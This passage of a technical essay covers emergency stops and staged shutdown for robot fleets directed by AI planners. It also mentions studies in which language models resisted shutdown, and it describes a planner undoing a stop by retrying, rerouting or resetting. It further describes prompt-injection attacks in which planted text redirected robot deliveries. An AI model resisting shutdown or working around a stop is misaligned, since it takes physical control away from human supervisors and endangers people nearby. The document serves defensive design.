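| Motor drive | It keeps to the last speed it received because the controller has frozen | A measured speed of zero and, if the stop cuts the power, a contact showing that the power is off |

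The delays add up. If the planner takes 2 seconds, the connector 0.1, the fleet manager up to 0.5, the gateway up to 1 and the robot's controller 0.05, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can travel about 5.5 metres before it begins to brake. With a heartbeat that times out after 200 milliseconds, it would travel 0.3 metres.

Each acknowledgement confirms only that the command reached the next component. If the fleet manager returns "accepted", it has the command, but the robots may not. The supervisor's screen should therefore show a robot as stopped only when the robot itself reports a speed of zero. If no report comes, the software can safely send the stop again, because repeating a stop does no harm, unlike repeating "drive forward two metres", which could move the robot too far.

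MCP adds little protection here. In its 2025 versions, a program can send a notice to cancel a tool call, but the receiver doesn't confirm the notice and may ignore it if the call has finished or can't be interrupted. Cancelling the call also doesn't necessarily stop the robot, which will still carry out an order such as "drive to bay 7" if the tool has already given it to the fleet manager.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the connector sends "drive to bay 7", gets no reply and queues a second copy. The supervisor's stop overtakes that copy and the robot halts. A latched robot ignores the copy while the stop lasts, but the copy may still be in the queue when somebody resets the robot. A counter that goes up by one at every reset prevents the robot from obeying the copy then. The robot accepts only commands that carry the new number, and the queued copy still carries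 the old one.

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, built software that links an AI planner to robot arms and tested it mainly in simulation. The planner chooses one tool call, a separate interface checks it, and an MCP service passes it to the robot. The interface allows only one action that changes the physical world at a time. If it is unclear whether a command got through, the interface requires a new observation before the next action, and it stops after several failed observations. This limits the effect of a lost message, because the robot has at most one action left to finish.

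They also offer a smaller version for the coding agent Codex, which has three robot tools: one to observe, one to mark a point in the image and one to move. None of these is a stop command, so a person needs another way to stop the arm while a movement is in progress.

### VDA 5050

VDA 5050 is a common interface between a fleet manager and mobile robots from different makers. The German car industry association published version 3.0 in spring 2026 and presents it as a way to run a mixed fleet from a single control system (VDA, 2026). Most vehicles still use version 2, according to a tutorial by FlowFuse (2026), which makes software for connecting industrial equipment.

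In version 2, every robot reports its emergency stop state to the fleet manager as one of four values: no stop, a stop that clears by itself, a stop that somebody has to acknowledge at the vehicle, or one that somebody has to acknowledge remotely. According to FlowFuse, version 3 renames the field "activeEmergencyStop" and drops the value for a stop that clears by itself. Dropping that value fits ISO 13850 better, because a stop that clears by itself doesn't latch.

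The new name creates a risk during the changeover. A gateway written for version 2 will not find the old field in a version 3 message. If the gateway's programmer treated a missing value as "no stop", the fleet manager will show a stopped robot as available and assign it work. Version 3 also moves the status of immediate commands, such as a pause, into a separate list, so a fleet manager that reads only the old list would miss the robot's confirmation that it has paused. A missing or unknown value should therefore count as a stop.

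Version 2 has no command that triggers an emergency stop. The fleet manager can only pause a robot or cancel its order, and a cancelled robot may continue to the next point on its route before it halts. The fleet manager sends both commands through a broker, a server that forwards messages, at the lowest delivery level of the MQTT messaging protocol. At this level, it sends each message once and gets no receipt from the broker, so it learns that a command arrived only when the robot's next status message reflects it.

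A lost connection doesn't stop the robot either. Under version 2, it keeps its order and drives to the end of the stretch of route that the fleet manager has already released. The recommended interval between keep-alive messages is about 15 seconds, and the MQTT broker waits one and a half intervals before it treats the connection as lost, so the fleet manager may not learn of the break for about 22.5 seconds. Continuing to drive is sensible in ordinary logistics, since a short gap in the Wi-Fi shouldn't halt a cart in the middle of a junction, but an emergency stop system needs the robot to stop when the connection is lost.

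VDA 5050 is not a safety-rated interface. Its messages have sequence numbers and time stamps, but robots don't have to stop when messages are late or missing. VDA (2026) publishes the specification as a recommendation that companies use at their own risk. A plant with carts from five makers can use VDA 5050 to see which carts have stopped, but the plant needs a separate safety-rated path to stop them, such as the radio heartbeat used in warehouses.

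### Open-RMF, the Robot Context Protocol and RCAN

Open-RMF is open-source software that coordinates robots from several makers in one building, along with its lifts and doors. When it receives a fire alarm signal, it interrupts the robots' tasks and directs them to parking places. This keeps the corridors clear for people leaving. Like California's order to clear an area, it does not help with a robot driving dangerously. The robots can resume their tasks when the alarm signal ends, without a reset at each machine.

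Open-RMF relies on an adapter for each make of robot, which a developer writes and which includes a function to stop the robot. Open-RMF uses this function for traffic control, but sets no safety rating for the function and no limit on how long the robot may take to stop.

*Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (Lee and Lau, 2025) describes an interface through which people and AI agents can control robots over ordinary web connections. Its four basic operations are read, write, execute and subscribe. The specification defines no emergency stop, heartbeat or watchdog, and leaves message priorities and delivery guarantees to future work.

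A developer could define a stop as just another action. The robot's side would then report the stop as "accepted", "in progress", "completed" or "failed", but "accepted" means only that the command has joined a queue, where it might wait behind a large request for map data.

The protocol's examples also include a remote command to reset the system after a fault. Lee and Lau consider an agent's ability to retry failed operations automatically an advantage. These two features combine badly when a robot has been stopped, because an agent whose drive command fails can use the reset and try again. Whoever installs the protocol should prevent the agent from resetting an emergency stop.

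RCAN, a draft protocol for robots that language models direct, has much more on stopping. Version 1.1.0, from March 2026, requires that:

- local safety checks and a local emergency stop take precedence over any remote command
- a robot that loses its network makes a safe stop within a set time, 3 seconds in the sample configuration
- each robot has a network address for emergency stops and responds to a request there within 500 milliseconds
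- messages with safety priority skip the queue and the limits on how many commands a user may send
- a robot in emergency stop acknowledges a command broadcast to the whole group but doesn't carry it out

The last rule prevents a careless fleet-wide command, such as "everyone go to the loading dock", from restarting a robot that somebody has stopped. The time limits give less protection than they appear to. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 3 metres in 3 seconds, and a response within 500 milliseconds shows only that the software has received the request, so the robot may still be moving.

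RCAN's example broadcast sends "stop all motors" as an ordinary instruction. On a robot with a language model, such instructions go to the model, which may take seconds to interpret them. A filter against malicious instructions may also block the message before it reaches the model. The dedicated stop address avoids both problems, so a fleet manager should use it instead.

The draft contains no procedure for clearing an emergency stop. It doesn't specify whether somebody has to be at the robot, what that person must check, or whether the robot may resume its old task. It gives its highest user role a "safety override" but also prohibits remote commands that bypass an emergency stop, and it doesn't explain how these two rules interact. The robot must make a safe stop when the network fails and switch to an onboard language model when the internet fails, but the draft doesn't specify whether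 it may start moving again under the onboard model.

### A stop inside the model

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts the stop command inside the model that directs the robot. It runs two copies of a vision-language model for one humanoid, and one copy works on a task while the other listens to the user. When the user calls out "stop", the listening copy generates a special halt token, which the surrounding software treats as a command. The software then interrupts the first copy's stream of movements and sends a final halt command to the robot.

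To teach the model to do this, the team took recordings of tasks, inserted a "Stop!" at random moments and trained the model to answer with the halt token. Before this training, the model never responded correctly to a request to stop. Afterwards, it responded correctly in every test, and the robot stopped in all 30 trials.

Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% at 95% confidence, so the result falls far short of what a safety rating requires. The team doesn't report how long the robot took to stop. The robot's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, and if stopping took as long, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel more than a metre before it stopped.

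In two out of 30 other trials, the user asked the robot to switch tasks, but the model only gave a spoken answer and the robot continued the old task. If the model misinterpreted a stop command in the same way, the robot would reply and keep working. The second copy of the model might not catch the mistake, because both copies have the same training.

Such a model is still useful for requesting a stop, because it can respond to a sentence like "not that one, the pan is hot".

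### A checking program between planner and robot

The stop can also go in an ordinary program that checks each command before the robot receives it. Such a program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same command in the same situation. In August 2026, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues at Arizona State University measured how much difference this makes in *Physical Agentic AI*, giving a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, control of two small robot crews.

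The first crew was a drone and a wheeled rover in simulation. The drone searched for a victim, and the rover drove to the position the drone found. The second crew was a Unitree humanoid that loaded objects onto a Unitree robot dog. The team used software stand-ins for the measurements on the second crew and ran the real robots only twice, as a demonstration.

Each crew faced 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a fault. The researchers varied what the planner knew and whether a program enforced the rules. The table gives the share of steps that the system sent to the robots even though the steps were invalid, for instance because the robot was unavailable or the destination didn't exist.

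| Setup | Drone and rover | Humanoid and robot dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planner has no list of the robots' skills | 53% | 94% |
| The planner has the list | 23% | 29% |
| The planner also has the workflow rules | 23% | 26% |
| The planner has the rules and a program enforces them | 0% | 0% |

Telling the planner the rules hardly helped once it had the list of skills. The last two rows differ only in enforcement. To rule out chance differences in planning, the team also ran identical plans for the second crew through both setups. The setup without enforcement sent out 9 invalid steps out of 35, while the one with enforcement sent out no invalid ones.

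The eight faults in the drone and rover scenarios were four unavailable robots, two destinations outside the permitted area and two errors in the victim's position. Without enforcement, all eight invalid commands went out, and six set a robot in motion. The navigation software stopped the other two by rejecting their malformed destinations. One rover drove towards an invalid destination until the 300-second time limit ended the trial. Enforcement blocked all eight commands.

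Unavailable robots matter most for emergency stops, because a robot that somebody has stopped is also unavailable. Without the check, the system sent commands to unavailable robots. If a stop were recorded only in the fleet manager, a drive command sent this way could end it.

More information also made some of the planner's mistakes harder to notice. When the user asked for a red cube to go to a "rooftop helipad" that wasn't on the map, the planner with the full rules chose a real but different destination. A check that only confirmed the destination existed would have passed the plan. The team's program also compared the plan with the user's request, so it rejected the plan.

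The samples were small, so finding zero invalid steps is compatible with a true rate of up to 8% for the first crew and 10% for the second. The same people also wrote the checks and chose the faults. A program of this kind blocks only what somebody thought to put in its rules, and the team leaves failures during a permitted action, such as a dropped object, to other software. The program also mainly checks new commands, so if a child runs into the path of a rover already moving towards a permitted destination, something else has to stop the rover.

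### Permission to work and permission to stop

A checking program can also test whether the user authorised an action. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) starts with the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to nurse station 101. According to a sign in the corridor, the station is closed and all packages should go to station 103. The route to 103 is safe, so a safety check would let the robot take it, even though nobody authorised the change.

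In one design, the operator signs a mission that lists the robot, the objects, the areas, the permitted actions and a deadline. One gate compares every proposed action with the signed mission, and a separate gate checks physical safety. The robot acts only if the action passes both. Only the operator or a supervisor may set the destination, so text that the camera picks up can't change it.

The two researchers ran 240 attacks on two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the false instruction in 109 of them, and the authorisation gate rejected the resulting action every time. The researchers call the results preliminary and haven't yet run the larger tests with a simulator or a robot control system. A deterministic gate should keep rejecting the same actions, so the more likely weak points are a mission that permits too much and a robot that mistakes one room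 for another.

Requiring two gates to approve every action is a good rule for ordinary work, but it can block an emergency stop. Suppose the hospital robot's mission expires at 14:30 and somebody shouts for it to halt at 14:31. If every action needs a valid mission, the gate blocks the halt. A design like AuthGuard-R therefore needs opposite defaults for missions and emergency actions. Missions should fail closed, so that the robot does no further work if a signature expires or a gate crashes. A few emergency actions should stay authorised in advance, so that they need no approval at the time.

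The list of emergency actions should be short. It should include halting for a cart and holding a load in place for an arm. "Drive to the nearest exit" is more doubtful, because an attacker or a faulty planner could then move the robot by declaring an emergency. The gate that admits only the next planned step must also admit emergency actions, since a stop is almost never the next planned step.

### A stop below the planner

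The third place for a stop command is in the robot's own controller, below the other two. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical robot that uses this arrangement while cutting tumours out of artificial hydrogel kidneys. Its planner is a program that moves through 15 fixed states, not a language model, but the arrangement would work with either.

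A process sends the planner's movements to the arms as a stream of commands, 500 a second for the cutting arm and 125 a second for the arm that holds the tissue. The human supervisor stops the robot by ending this process. When the commands cease, a watchdog in each arm's driver applies a controlled stop within one control period, which is 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 for the other. This works even if the planner is partway through a step or isn't running.

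Stopping the cutting arm in time depends on its speed limit as much as on the watchdog. The arm moves at no more than 2 mm/s in tissue, so it travels at most 0.004 mm in one control period. The supervisor is much slower, but the team aims to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour, which gives the supervisor about 3 seconds to notice an error and react before the needle reaches the tumour.

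Stopping the arm doesn't switch off the electric cutting needle, which could burn the tissue if it stayed in one place, so an assistant has to pull the needle's power cable. The assistant can also use the arm's control panel to block all outside commands, after which the arms hold still. Many other robots have equipment that must be stopped separately. For example, a cart's brakes don't stop the conveyor on top of it, and a painting robot may keep spraying after it stops moving.

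The supervisor never had to use the emergency halt in eight operations with the full system, but used it once in four operations with a simpler version that didn't update its picture of the kidney. Twelve operations are far too few to establish a failure rate. The supervisor ends the process from an ordinary Ubuntu computer, which could freeze, rather than with a safety-rated emergency stop button.

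A watchdog at this level doesn't track what the robot is doing, so it can stop an arm in the middle of a cut or a humanoid in the middle of a step. For the humanoid, the controlled stop has to include regaining balance. But the watchdog has very few parts that can fail, and engineers can test each of them. A sensible system lets the model and the checking program request an early, gentle stop, and leaves the final stop to the controller and the safety circuit.

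### Stopping without the planner's cooperation

Even when the planner isn't the source of the danger, it may have crashed, be waiting for a server, or have misunderstood what the supervisor typed. In some published experiments, language models have acted to avoid or delay their own shutdown. An engineer doesn't need to estimate how likely a particular model is to do this, because a stop that works when the planner has crashed also works when it resists.

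An AI planner can undo a stop just by trying to finish its task. If that task is to deliver a parcel, the planner treats a stopped robot like any other obstacle. It may send the command again, use a different tool that reaches the same robot, or assign the job to a second robot, which then drives into the aisle where somebody is lying injured. The stop therefore has to act at a point that every command to the motors passes through, usually on the robot itself. The fleet manager also has to close the area to new tasks until a person reopens it.

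The planner should still receive a message that the robots have stopped and that only a person can restart them. This prevents hundreds of useless retries, which could fill the queues that other messages use. But the stop must not wait for the planner to confirm that message.

### Ten robots, three vendors and a crashed connector

Suppose an AI planner directs ten warehouse carts through one connector, and the connector crashes while all ten are moving. The radio network, the gateways and the robots still work. The three vendors have made different choices about how much each command contains:

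| Vendor | What each robot has received | What it does after the crash | Distance until it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, four robots | The next 12 metres of its route | Drives to the end of that stretch at 1.5 m/s and waits, after about 8 seconds | 12 m |
| B, three robots | A destination 60 metres away | Completes the whole trip at 1.5 m/s, in about 40 seconds | 60 m |
| C, three robots | A speed of 1 m/s, valid for half a second | Brakes at 2 m/s² when the half second runs out | 0.75 m |

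A heartbeat between the gateways and the robots wouldn't have changed this, because the gateways were still running and would have kept sending it. A heartbeat meant to stop the robots when the planner's commands cease has to start at the planner's end and pass through the connector.

Stopping all ten robots every time a connector crashes would cause many nuisance stops. If nothing else is wrong, vendor B's carts do little harm by finishing their trips, and their own scanners still protect people in their path. A reasonable compromise is to let each cart finish a short stretch and then wait. To allow this, vendor B should release its routes in pieces, as vendor A does.

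Robots that work together are the exception. If a cart from vendor A and a cart from vendor C carry a long beam between them, vendor C's cart stops within a metre while vendor A's keeps pulling for up to 12 metres. Robots that share a load need a shared watchdog, so that they all stop when one does.

Suppose the supervisor sees a worker fall in front of the carts and types "stop everything" two seconds after the crash. The planner calls the stop tool, but the connector doesn't respond and seven carts keep driving. The supervisor may lose several more seconds waiting for a reply. A stop button that works through a safety controller bypasses the connector. If pressing it ends the safety heartbeat and the carts time out after 200 milliseconds, a cart moving at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops within about 0.9 metres, whichever vendor made it.

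The restart can cause a second accident. Many systems restart a crashed program automatically, perhaps five seconds later, and the new copy may resend unconfirmed commands from before the crash. The latched carts ignore these commands. After the worker is safe and somebody has reset the carts, the counter described earlier makes them reject any old commands still in a queue. The fleet manager should then get each robot's position and load before the planner makes a new plan, because the planner's data about the warehouse is from before the crash.

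A site can test all of this on a quiet evening. An engineer shuts down the connector while the ten carts are driving, notes how far each one travels, and presses the stop button. The engineer then repeats the test by shutting down the fleet manager and each gateway in turn, because a cart may stop correctly when one program fails but keep driving when another does.

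## Stopping in stages: the circuit breaker applied to robots

A circuit breaker cuts off the faulty part of a system so that the rest can keep working. Electricians use breakers in buildings, and programmers have borrowed the idea for software. Some recent proposals would do something similar for robots by withdrawing an AI system's permissions in steps before cutting the power.

### Breakers in buildings and in software

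An electrical breaker opens when the current exceeds a set limit. A large building has several in series, for instance one for the whole building, one for each floor and one for each room. If a kettle short-circuits, only the breaker for that room should open. The Electrical Installation Guide's *Coordination between circuit-breakers* calls this selectivity. The simplest way to achieve it is to give the breakers nearer the supply a higher limit or a longer delay.

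Settings that work for a small fault can fail for a large one. In an example hosted by the electrical supplier TLC Direct, a 5-amp fuse and a 10-amp breaker protect the same circuit. At 50 amps the fuse acts first, melting after 0.56 seconds, while the breaker would take 24 seconds to open. At 180 amps the breaker acts first, opening after 0.016 seconds, while the fuse would take 0.12 seconds to melt.

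Some breakers coordinate through a signal wire. When a breaker detects a fault, it signals the next one upstream, which then waits for a set delay before it opens. The breaker just above the fault gets no signal, so it opens almost at once. The signal can delay the upstream breaker but not disable it, and it doesn't affect the instant response to very large currents.

In software, the breaker is a small program between an application and a service that may fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states:

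- **Closed:** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** After too many failures within a given period, the breaker rejects every request immediately and starts a timer.
- **Half-open:** When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If one fails, it reopens and restarts the timer.

### What carries over to robots

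A circuit breaker for a robot fleet can use measured limits, stop the smallest affected part of the fleet first, and test recovery on a small scale. It should also be outside the AI planner, as *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) requires for software agents. The breaker in that paper can allow an action, pause the agent or halt it.

The main difference is that a robot can still hurt someone after the breaker opens, whereas a lamp without power or a rejected database request is harmless. A robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed could drop the patient if it loses power, or leave the patient hanging if it only stops accepting commands. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns of the same danger with robots that hold people up, carry something dangerous or have to keep their balance. Its alternatives to stopping at once include stable support, safe unloading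 and transfer to a human.

The half-open state is also riskier for robots, because a failed trial can injure someone. A breaker that retries when a timer runs out would violate the latching rule for emergency stops. A manual reset, which Microsoft recommends offering where recovery times vary greatly, suits robots better. Microsoft also suggests that a breaker can record rejected requests and replay them later, but this could make robots carry out outdated orders.

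Automatic recovery is more acceptable after some protective stops. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), if a robot stopped because an operator was present, the specification ISO/TS 15066 lets it resume by itself under defined conditions.

### ARC-2's six steps

ARC-2, the draft by Eide and Holt that separates withdrawing permission from stopping motion, uses the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Withdrawing its authorisation halfway could cause the injury that the safeguard exists to prevent. The draft therefore proposes a gradual transition:

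1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a fallback mode with fewer capabilities.
2. It slows down and keeps only as much autonomy as it needs to reach a safe point in the task.
3. It brings the current action to that point, for instance by returning the patient to a supported position or setting down a load.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition and what triggered the transition.
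5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. After a collision, a breach of a force limit or a sudden exit from its permitted area, it may have to make a category 0 stop at once, whatever it is doing.

ARC-2 sets no times for these steps. The authorisation for each site must state how long the robot may wait for a person in step 4, and what it does if no qualified person is available. Eide and Holt leave the other times to studies of particular tasks, but without a limit on step 3, a faulty robot could keep moving for minutes before it completes the step. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes robot software with fixed limits. A request to the model that plans a recovery may take at most ten seconds, and the whole recovery may take at most 60 seconds. The software aborts the recovery if it can't verify a required condition.

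Step 6 undermines the purpose of the other five. If the robot exceeds a force limit while it is holding the patient, cutting its power could drop or trap the patient. The draft is also ambiguous, because a collision starts the whole transition under its list of triggers, but step 6 allows the robot to skip to the end. Step 6 would be safer if it required the fastest stop that is safe for that machine and task.

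The draft also doesn't specify what software runs the fallback mode. If the AI planner that has just lost its authorisation also lowers the patient, the robot still depends on a suspect planner. A separate, simpler controller should run the fallback mode.

Nobody has tested the protocol, even in simulation, and Eide and Holt call this the most important gap in their framework. They also do not settle whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs its own safety rating. Their company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

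### Approved exit states

Step 3 works only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as a safe point. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers should define approved exit states for robots whose authorisation may be withdrawn. Stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. Withdrawn permission also differs from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but unauthorised.

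A robot usually needs several exit states, one for each phase of its task. For example, an arm that pours hot liquid from a jug can put the jug back if it hasn't started pouring. Halfway through, it should tilt the jug upright and then set it down. If someone's hand is under the spout, it should tilt the jug upright and hold still.

Some factories already have part of this. PackML, a standard for packaging machines, defines states such as "held" and "aborted", and ISA-88 does something similar for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Many valves have a spring that moves them to a fail position, open or shut, when the power goes out. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking how much of the robot's work these already cover.

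*ECM Contracts* (2026) suggests having each software module for a robot declare its safe-stop action, the state it can return to, the number of retries it may make and the conditions for calling a human. An operator could then refuse to install a module that declares no safe-stop action. The declaration doesn't prove that the action works, but a tester can compare the robot's behaviour with it.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) almost reverses ARC-2's order. When the robot has no acceptable action left, it tries a safe stop before it backs up, makes a new plan or asks a person to steer. The scheme assumes that engineers have verified a braking manoeuvre for every state the robot operates in. This is realistic for a cart, but a robot holding a patient may have no such manoeuvre.

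### What should trip one robot, a zone or the fleet

A breaker needs conditions that software or sensors can measure. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) sorts such conditions into three kinds. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions halt the robot immediately. For a robot carrying soup, "speed below 0.5 m/s" could be an invariant, "lid closed" a guard before lifting, and "contact with a person" an abort condition.

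The next table suggests how far a trip should reach. The thresholds are examples, and each site would have to set its own.

| Signal | Trip one robot | Trip its zone | Trip the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed heartbeats | It misses four in a row | The zone's stop button loses its connection | The central safety controller fails its self-test |
| Speed or force | It exceeds its limit once | It is still moving too fast one second after its own trip | Robots in three zones exceed the same limit within a minute |
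| Rejected commands | It rejects three in a minute | Several robots reject orders to enter the same closed aisle | Robots in three zones reject orders from the same sender |
| Distance from the planned route | It is more than half a metre off | Several robots slip at the same spot, perhaps on a wet floor | Robots in three zones drift in the same way, perhaps after an update |

Similar deviations in many robots suggest a common-cause failure, because independent faults rarely coincide. If a fleet of 100 robots averages one isolated trip an hour, the chance that another follows within a minute is about 1 in 60, so two trips coincide about every 60 hours. The chance that two more follow within the minute is about 1 in 7,200, so three coincide only about every 300 days. It is therefore reasonable to stop the whole fleet when three robots trip within a minute, but stopping it after two would halt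 it needlessly every few days.

Like an electrical breaker signaling another over a wire, a robot that detects its own fault can also tell the zone's controller that it is stopping. The controller then waits one second and checks the robot's speed with an independent sensor before deciding whether to stop the whole zone. If the controller detects a fault without receiving this message, it stops the zone at once. A hacked robot could send a false message, but that would delay the zone stop by only one second.

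The thresholds need checking too. Ugbomeh's sample code combines several warning signs into a risk score with a maximum of 1, pausing an agent at 0.60 and halting it at 0.80. Detected secrets, such as passwords, account for 0.25 of that maximum, but a separate rule halts the agent for those before the program calculates the score. The calculated score therefore can't exceed 0.75, which is enough to pause the agent but not to halt it. The code is a short illustration and has other limits that do halt the agent, but the same mistake in a robot's breaker could go unnoticed for years.

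Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026), in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, propose a way to close off less than 1% of a site's area while robots elsewhere keep working. Robots already inside this "dead zone" stay there. In the basic version, robots whose routes cross the zone drive on until they enter it, then stop. Stopping there keeps them out of the way of the rest of the fleet, but entering the zone would be dangerous if an injured person were inside.

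In another version, robots that are far enough away drive around the dead zone. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that these robots won't collide if they keep a minimum distance from one another. The proof assumes a simplified grid in which every robot follows its planned path and messages arrive without delay. A dead zone is therefore suitable for a spill or a broken-down cart, but not for a compromised fleet manager, because that program might be planning the detours.

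### A hospital that no longer trusts its fleet manager

Suppose a hospital's security staff notice that the fleet manager is sending orders nobody gave, and that robots in three wards have rejected them. Six wheeled carriers are delivering linen and medicine. A robot arm is holding a 15-kilogram tray of surgical instruments, a humanoid is unpacking boxes in a storeroom, and a drone is taking blood samples to another building.

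Shutting down the fleet manager's program may not stop the robots, because they may already have its orders. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* makes the same point about payments, which can still go through after the AI agent that ordered them has stopped. It also reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network links as well as stop the agent's processes.

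In this example, the robots receive a heartbeat from a separate safety controller, and each has an onboard safety controller that stores its approved exits. The hospital responds as follows:

1. A supervisor turns a key, and the heartbeat changes from "normal" to "exit".
2. The onboard safety controllers block new orders from the fleet manager and delete the ones in the queue.
3. Each robot carries out its stored exit at reduced speed.
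4. A robot that exceeds its time limit switches to its fallback.
5. Security staff disconnect the fleet manager from the network and preserve its logs.

If the heartbeat disappears altogether, the carriers brake at once and the other machines carry out their exits.

| Machine | Safe state | Time limit | Fallback | Restart order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled carriers | Parked with brakes on, clear of doors and lifts | 10 seconds | Brake on the spot, and staff push the carrier clear | 1, one carrier at a time |
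| Arm with a tray | Tray on the nearest table, then power off | 20 seconds | Joint brakes hold the arm, a spring keeps the gripper shut, and staff keep people out from underneath | 2 |
| Humanoid | Kneeling, then power off | 2 seconds to a balanced stand, 30 to kneel | Keep standing under power while staff clear the area around it | 3 |
| Drone | On the nearest approved landing pad, motors off | 90 seconds | Land on mapped clear ground | 4 |

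The time limits are assumptions, but a hospital could calculate its own in the same way. A carrier moving at 0.3 m/s covers 3 metres in ten seconds, enough to clear a doorway. A drone 600 metres from its pad needs 75 seconds to fly back at 8 m/s, plus 15 to land.

The time that matters most for security is how long the attacker keeps control, which is much shorter than the time the robots take to stop. If the new heartbeat reaches the robots in 0.2 seconds, the attacker loses control of them at that point, although the drone keeps flying for another minute and a half. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator, the part that moves the robot.

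The hospital also has to check that its robots can stop without hitting each other. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that two robots can each brake within their limits and still come too close to each other. Suppose an empty carrier and a loaded one behind it are both moving at 1.5 m/s when somebody presses the emergency stop. The empty one brakes at 3 m/s² and stops in 0.375 metres. The loaded one brakes at only 1 m/s² and needs 1.125 metres, so it hits the carrier in front unless the gap was at least 0.75 metres.

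Before the restart, security staff rebuild the fleet manager from a clean copy, replace its keys and compare its maps and speed limits with the approved versions. They also have to check the exits stored on the robots, in case the attacker changed them. *Physical AI* points out that restarting software doesn't restore the physical situation, and that a robot in a safe state may still be unable to finish its task. Someone has to find out where each robot is, what it is holding and whether the blood samples are still usable.

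Eide and Holt propose returning permission in stages too. A robot begins in "shadow mode", in which a person confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out. A supervised trial follows, and then an audit that must find the cause and confirm the repair. A robot whose authorisation has been revoked also needs full recertification.

The hospital could begin with one empty carrier in a closed corridor, as a half-open breaker begins with a few requests. The carriers go first because they are the easiest to stop if the trouble returns. If the carrier makes 20 trips without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The trips would reveal gross mistakes, but an attacker's program could wait until the trial is over, so the clean rebuild is better evidence that the attacker is gone. If any trial fails, the restart halts for every machine.

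### When an immediate stop must override the stages

Stages add delay and complexity. Even for software, Microsoft warns that a circuit breaker can be unnecessarily complex and that waiting for it to reset may take too long. With robots, somebody can lose a hand during a delay, and each added stage can also fail. A fleet with four kinds of machine and three stages for each has 12 stages to design and test.

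This is a good reason to use as few stages as possible. A carrier on an open floor needs only one, braking. More stages are worth having where an immediate stop would do harm, as with the patient, the tray or the drone. The delay has a limit if each robot measures it on its own clock and never waits for the planner or a person to agree.

Stages also let staff act on weak evidence. Suppose the hospital has one suspicious alert a month and one real attack every five years, so only one alert in 60 is real. If every alert halted the whole fleet, staff would soon start ignoring them, but they might well accept ten minutes at half speed for each alert. Eide and Holt likewise argue that a trigger that is often wrong should cause little disruption.

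An immediate stop should override the stages when:

- somebody presses an emergency stop button
- a robot hits a person, or exceeds its limit on speed or force
- a robot departs from its approved exit
- the exit stored on the robot may itself have been tampered with

"Immediate" still means the fastest stop that is safe for the machine. A carrier brakes, and a humanoid comes to a balanced stand. An arm that is pressing someone against a wall has to ease off, because locking its brakes would keep the person trapped. Chepuri and Srivastava include releasing dangerous force among the few actions a robot could take without fresh approval.

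If the attacker may have changed the robots' software, some machines no longer have a safe option. The hospital can cut power to the carriers and the arm, whose brakes and gripper hold without it. Staff can move everyone away from the humanoid and then let it fall. The drone needs a separate way to end its flight, such as a parachute that its main computer can't block.

Once a robot has begun to stop, later signals should only be able to speed up the stop. If somebody presses the button while the robot is lowering a tray, it skips ahead to a later stage. If the suspicious orders stop coming, it still completes its exit and waits for a person.

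### Drills and proof tests

A fallback may go unused for years, and it can break without anyone noticing. A proof test is a regular check meant to find such hidden faults. If a part develops dangerous faults at a rate λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, the average chance that it won't work when needed is roughly

λ × T / 2

If a part develops one fault per 100,000 hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the chance that it has already failed when it is needed is about 4.4%. With a monthly test, the chance is about 0.4%. Testing reduces the risk this much only if it exercises the part completely. For example, staff can test the arm's brakes by cutting its power while it holds a weight over an empty floor, and they can test the drone's parachute release on the ground.

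Proof tests don't show whether an exit is suitable for every moment of a task. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds and stopping is dangerous only during the three seconds when the load passes from one gripper to another. A random test has a 5% chance of hitting those three seconds, so engineers would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of hitting them at least once. They should also test the handovers, lifts and doorways they already know to be awkward.

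A stop drill should include queued orders. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, outlines such a drill for AI agents that manage networks. An employee gives the agent several harmless tasks, withdraws its permission halfway through, and checks independently whether the queued and delegated actions stopped. For robots, the independent check could be a camera that measures their speed.

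Some drills should include the whole fleet. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing AI agents while they work as a team. It cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part although they were meant to work separately. With robots, a joint drill also reveals physical conflicts, such as two carriers choosing the same parking place.

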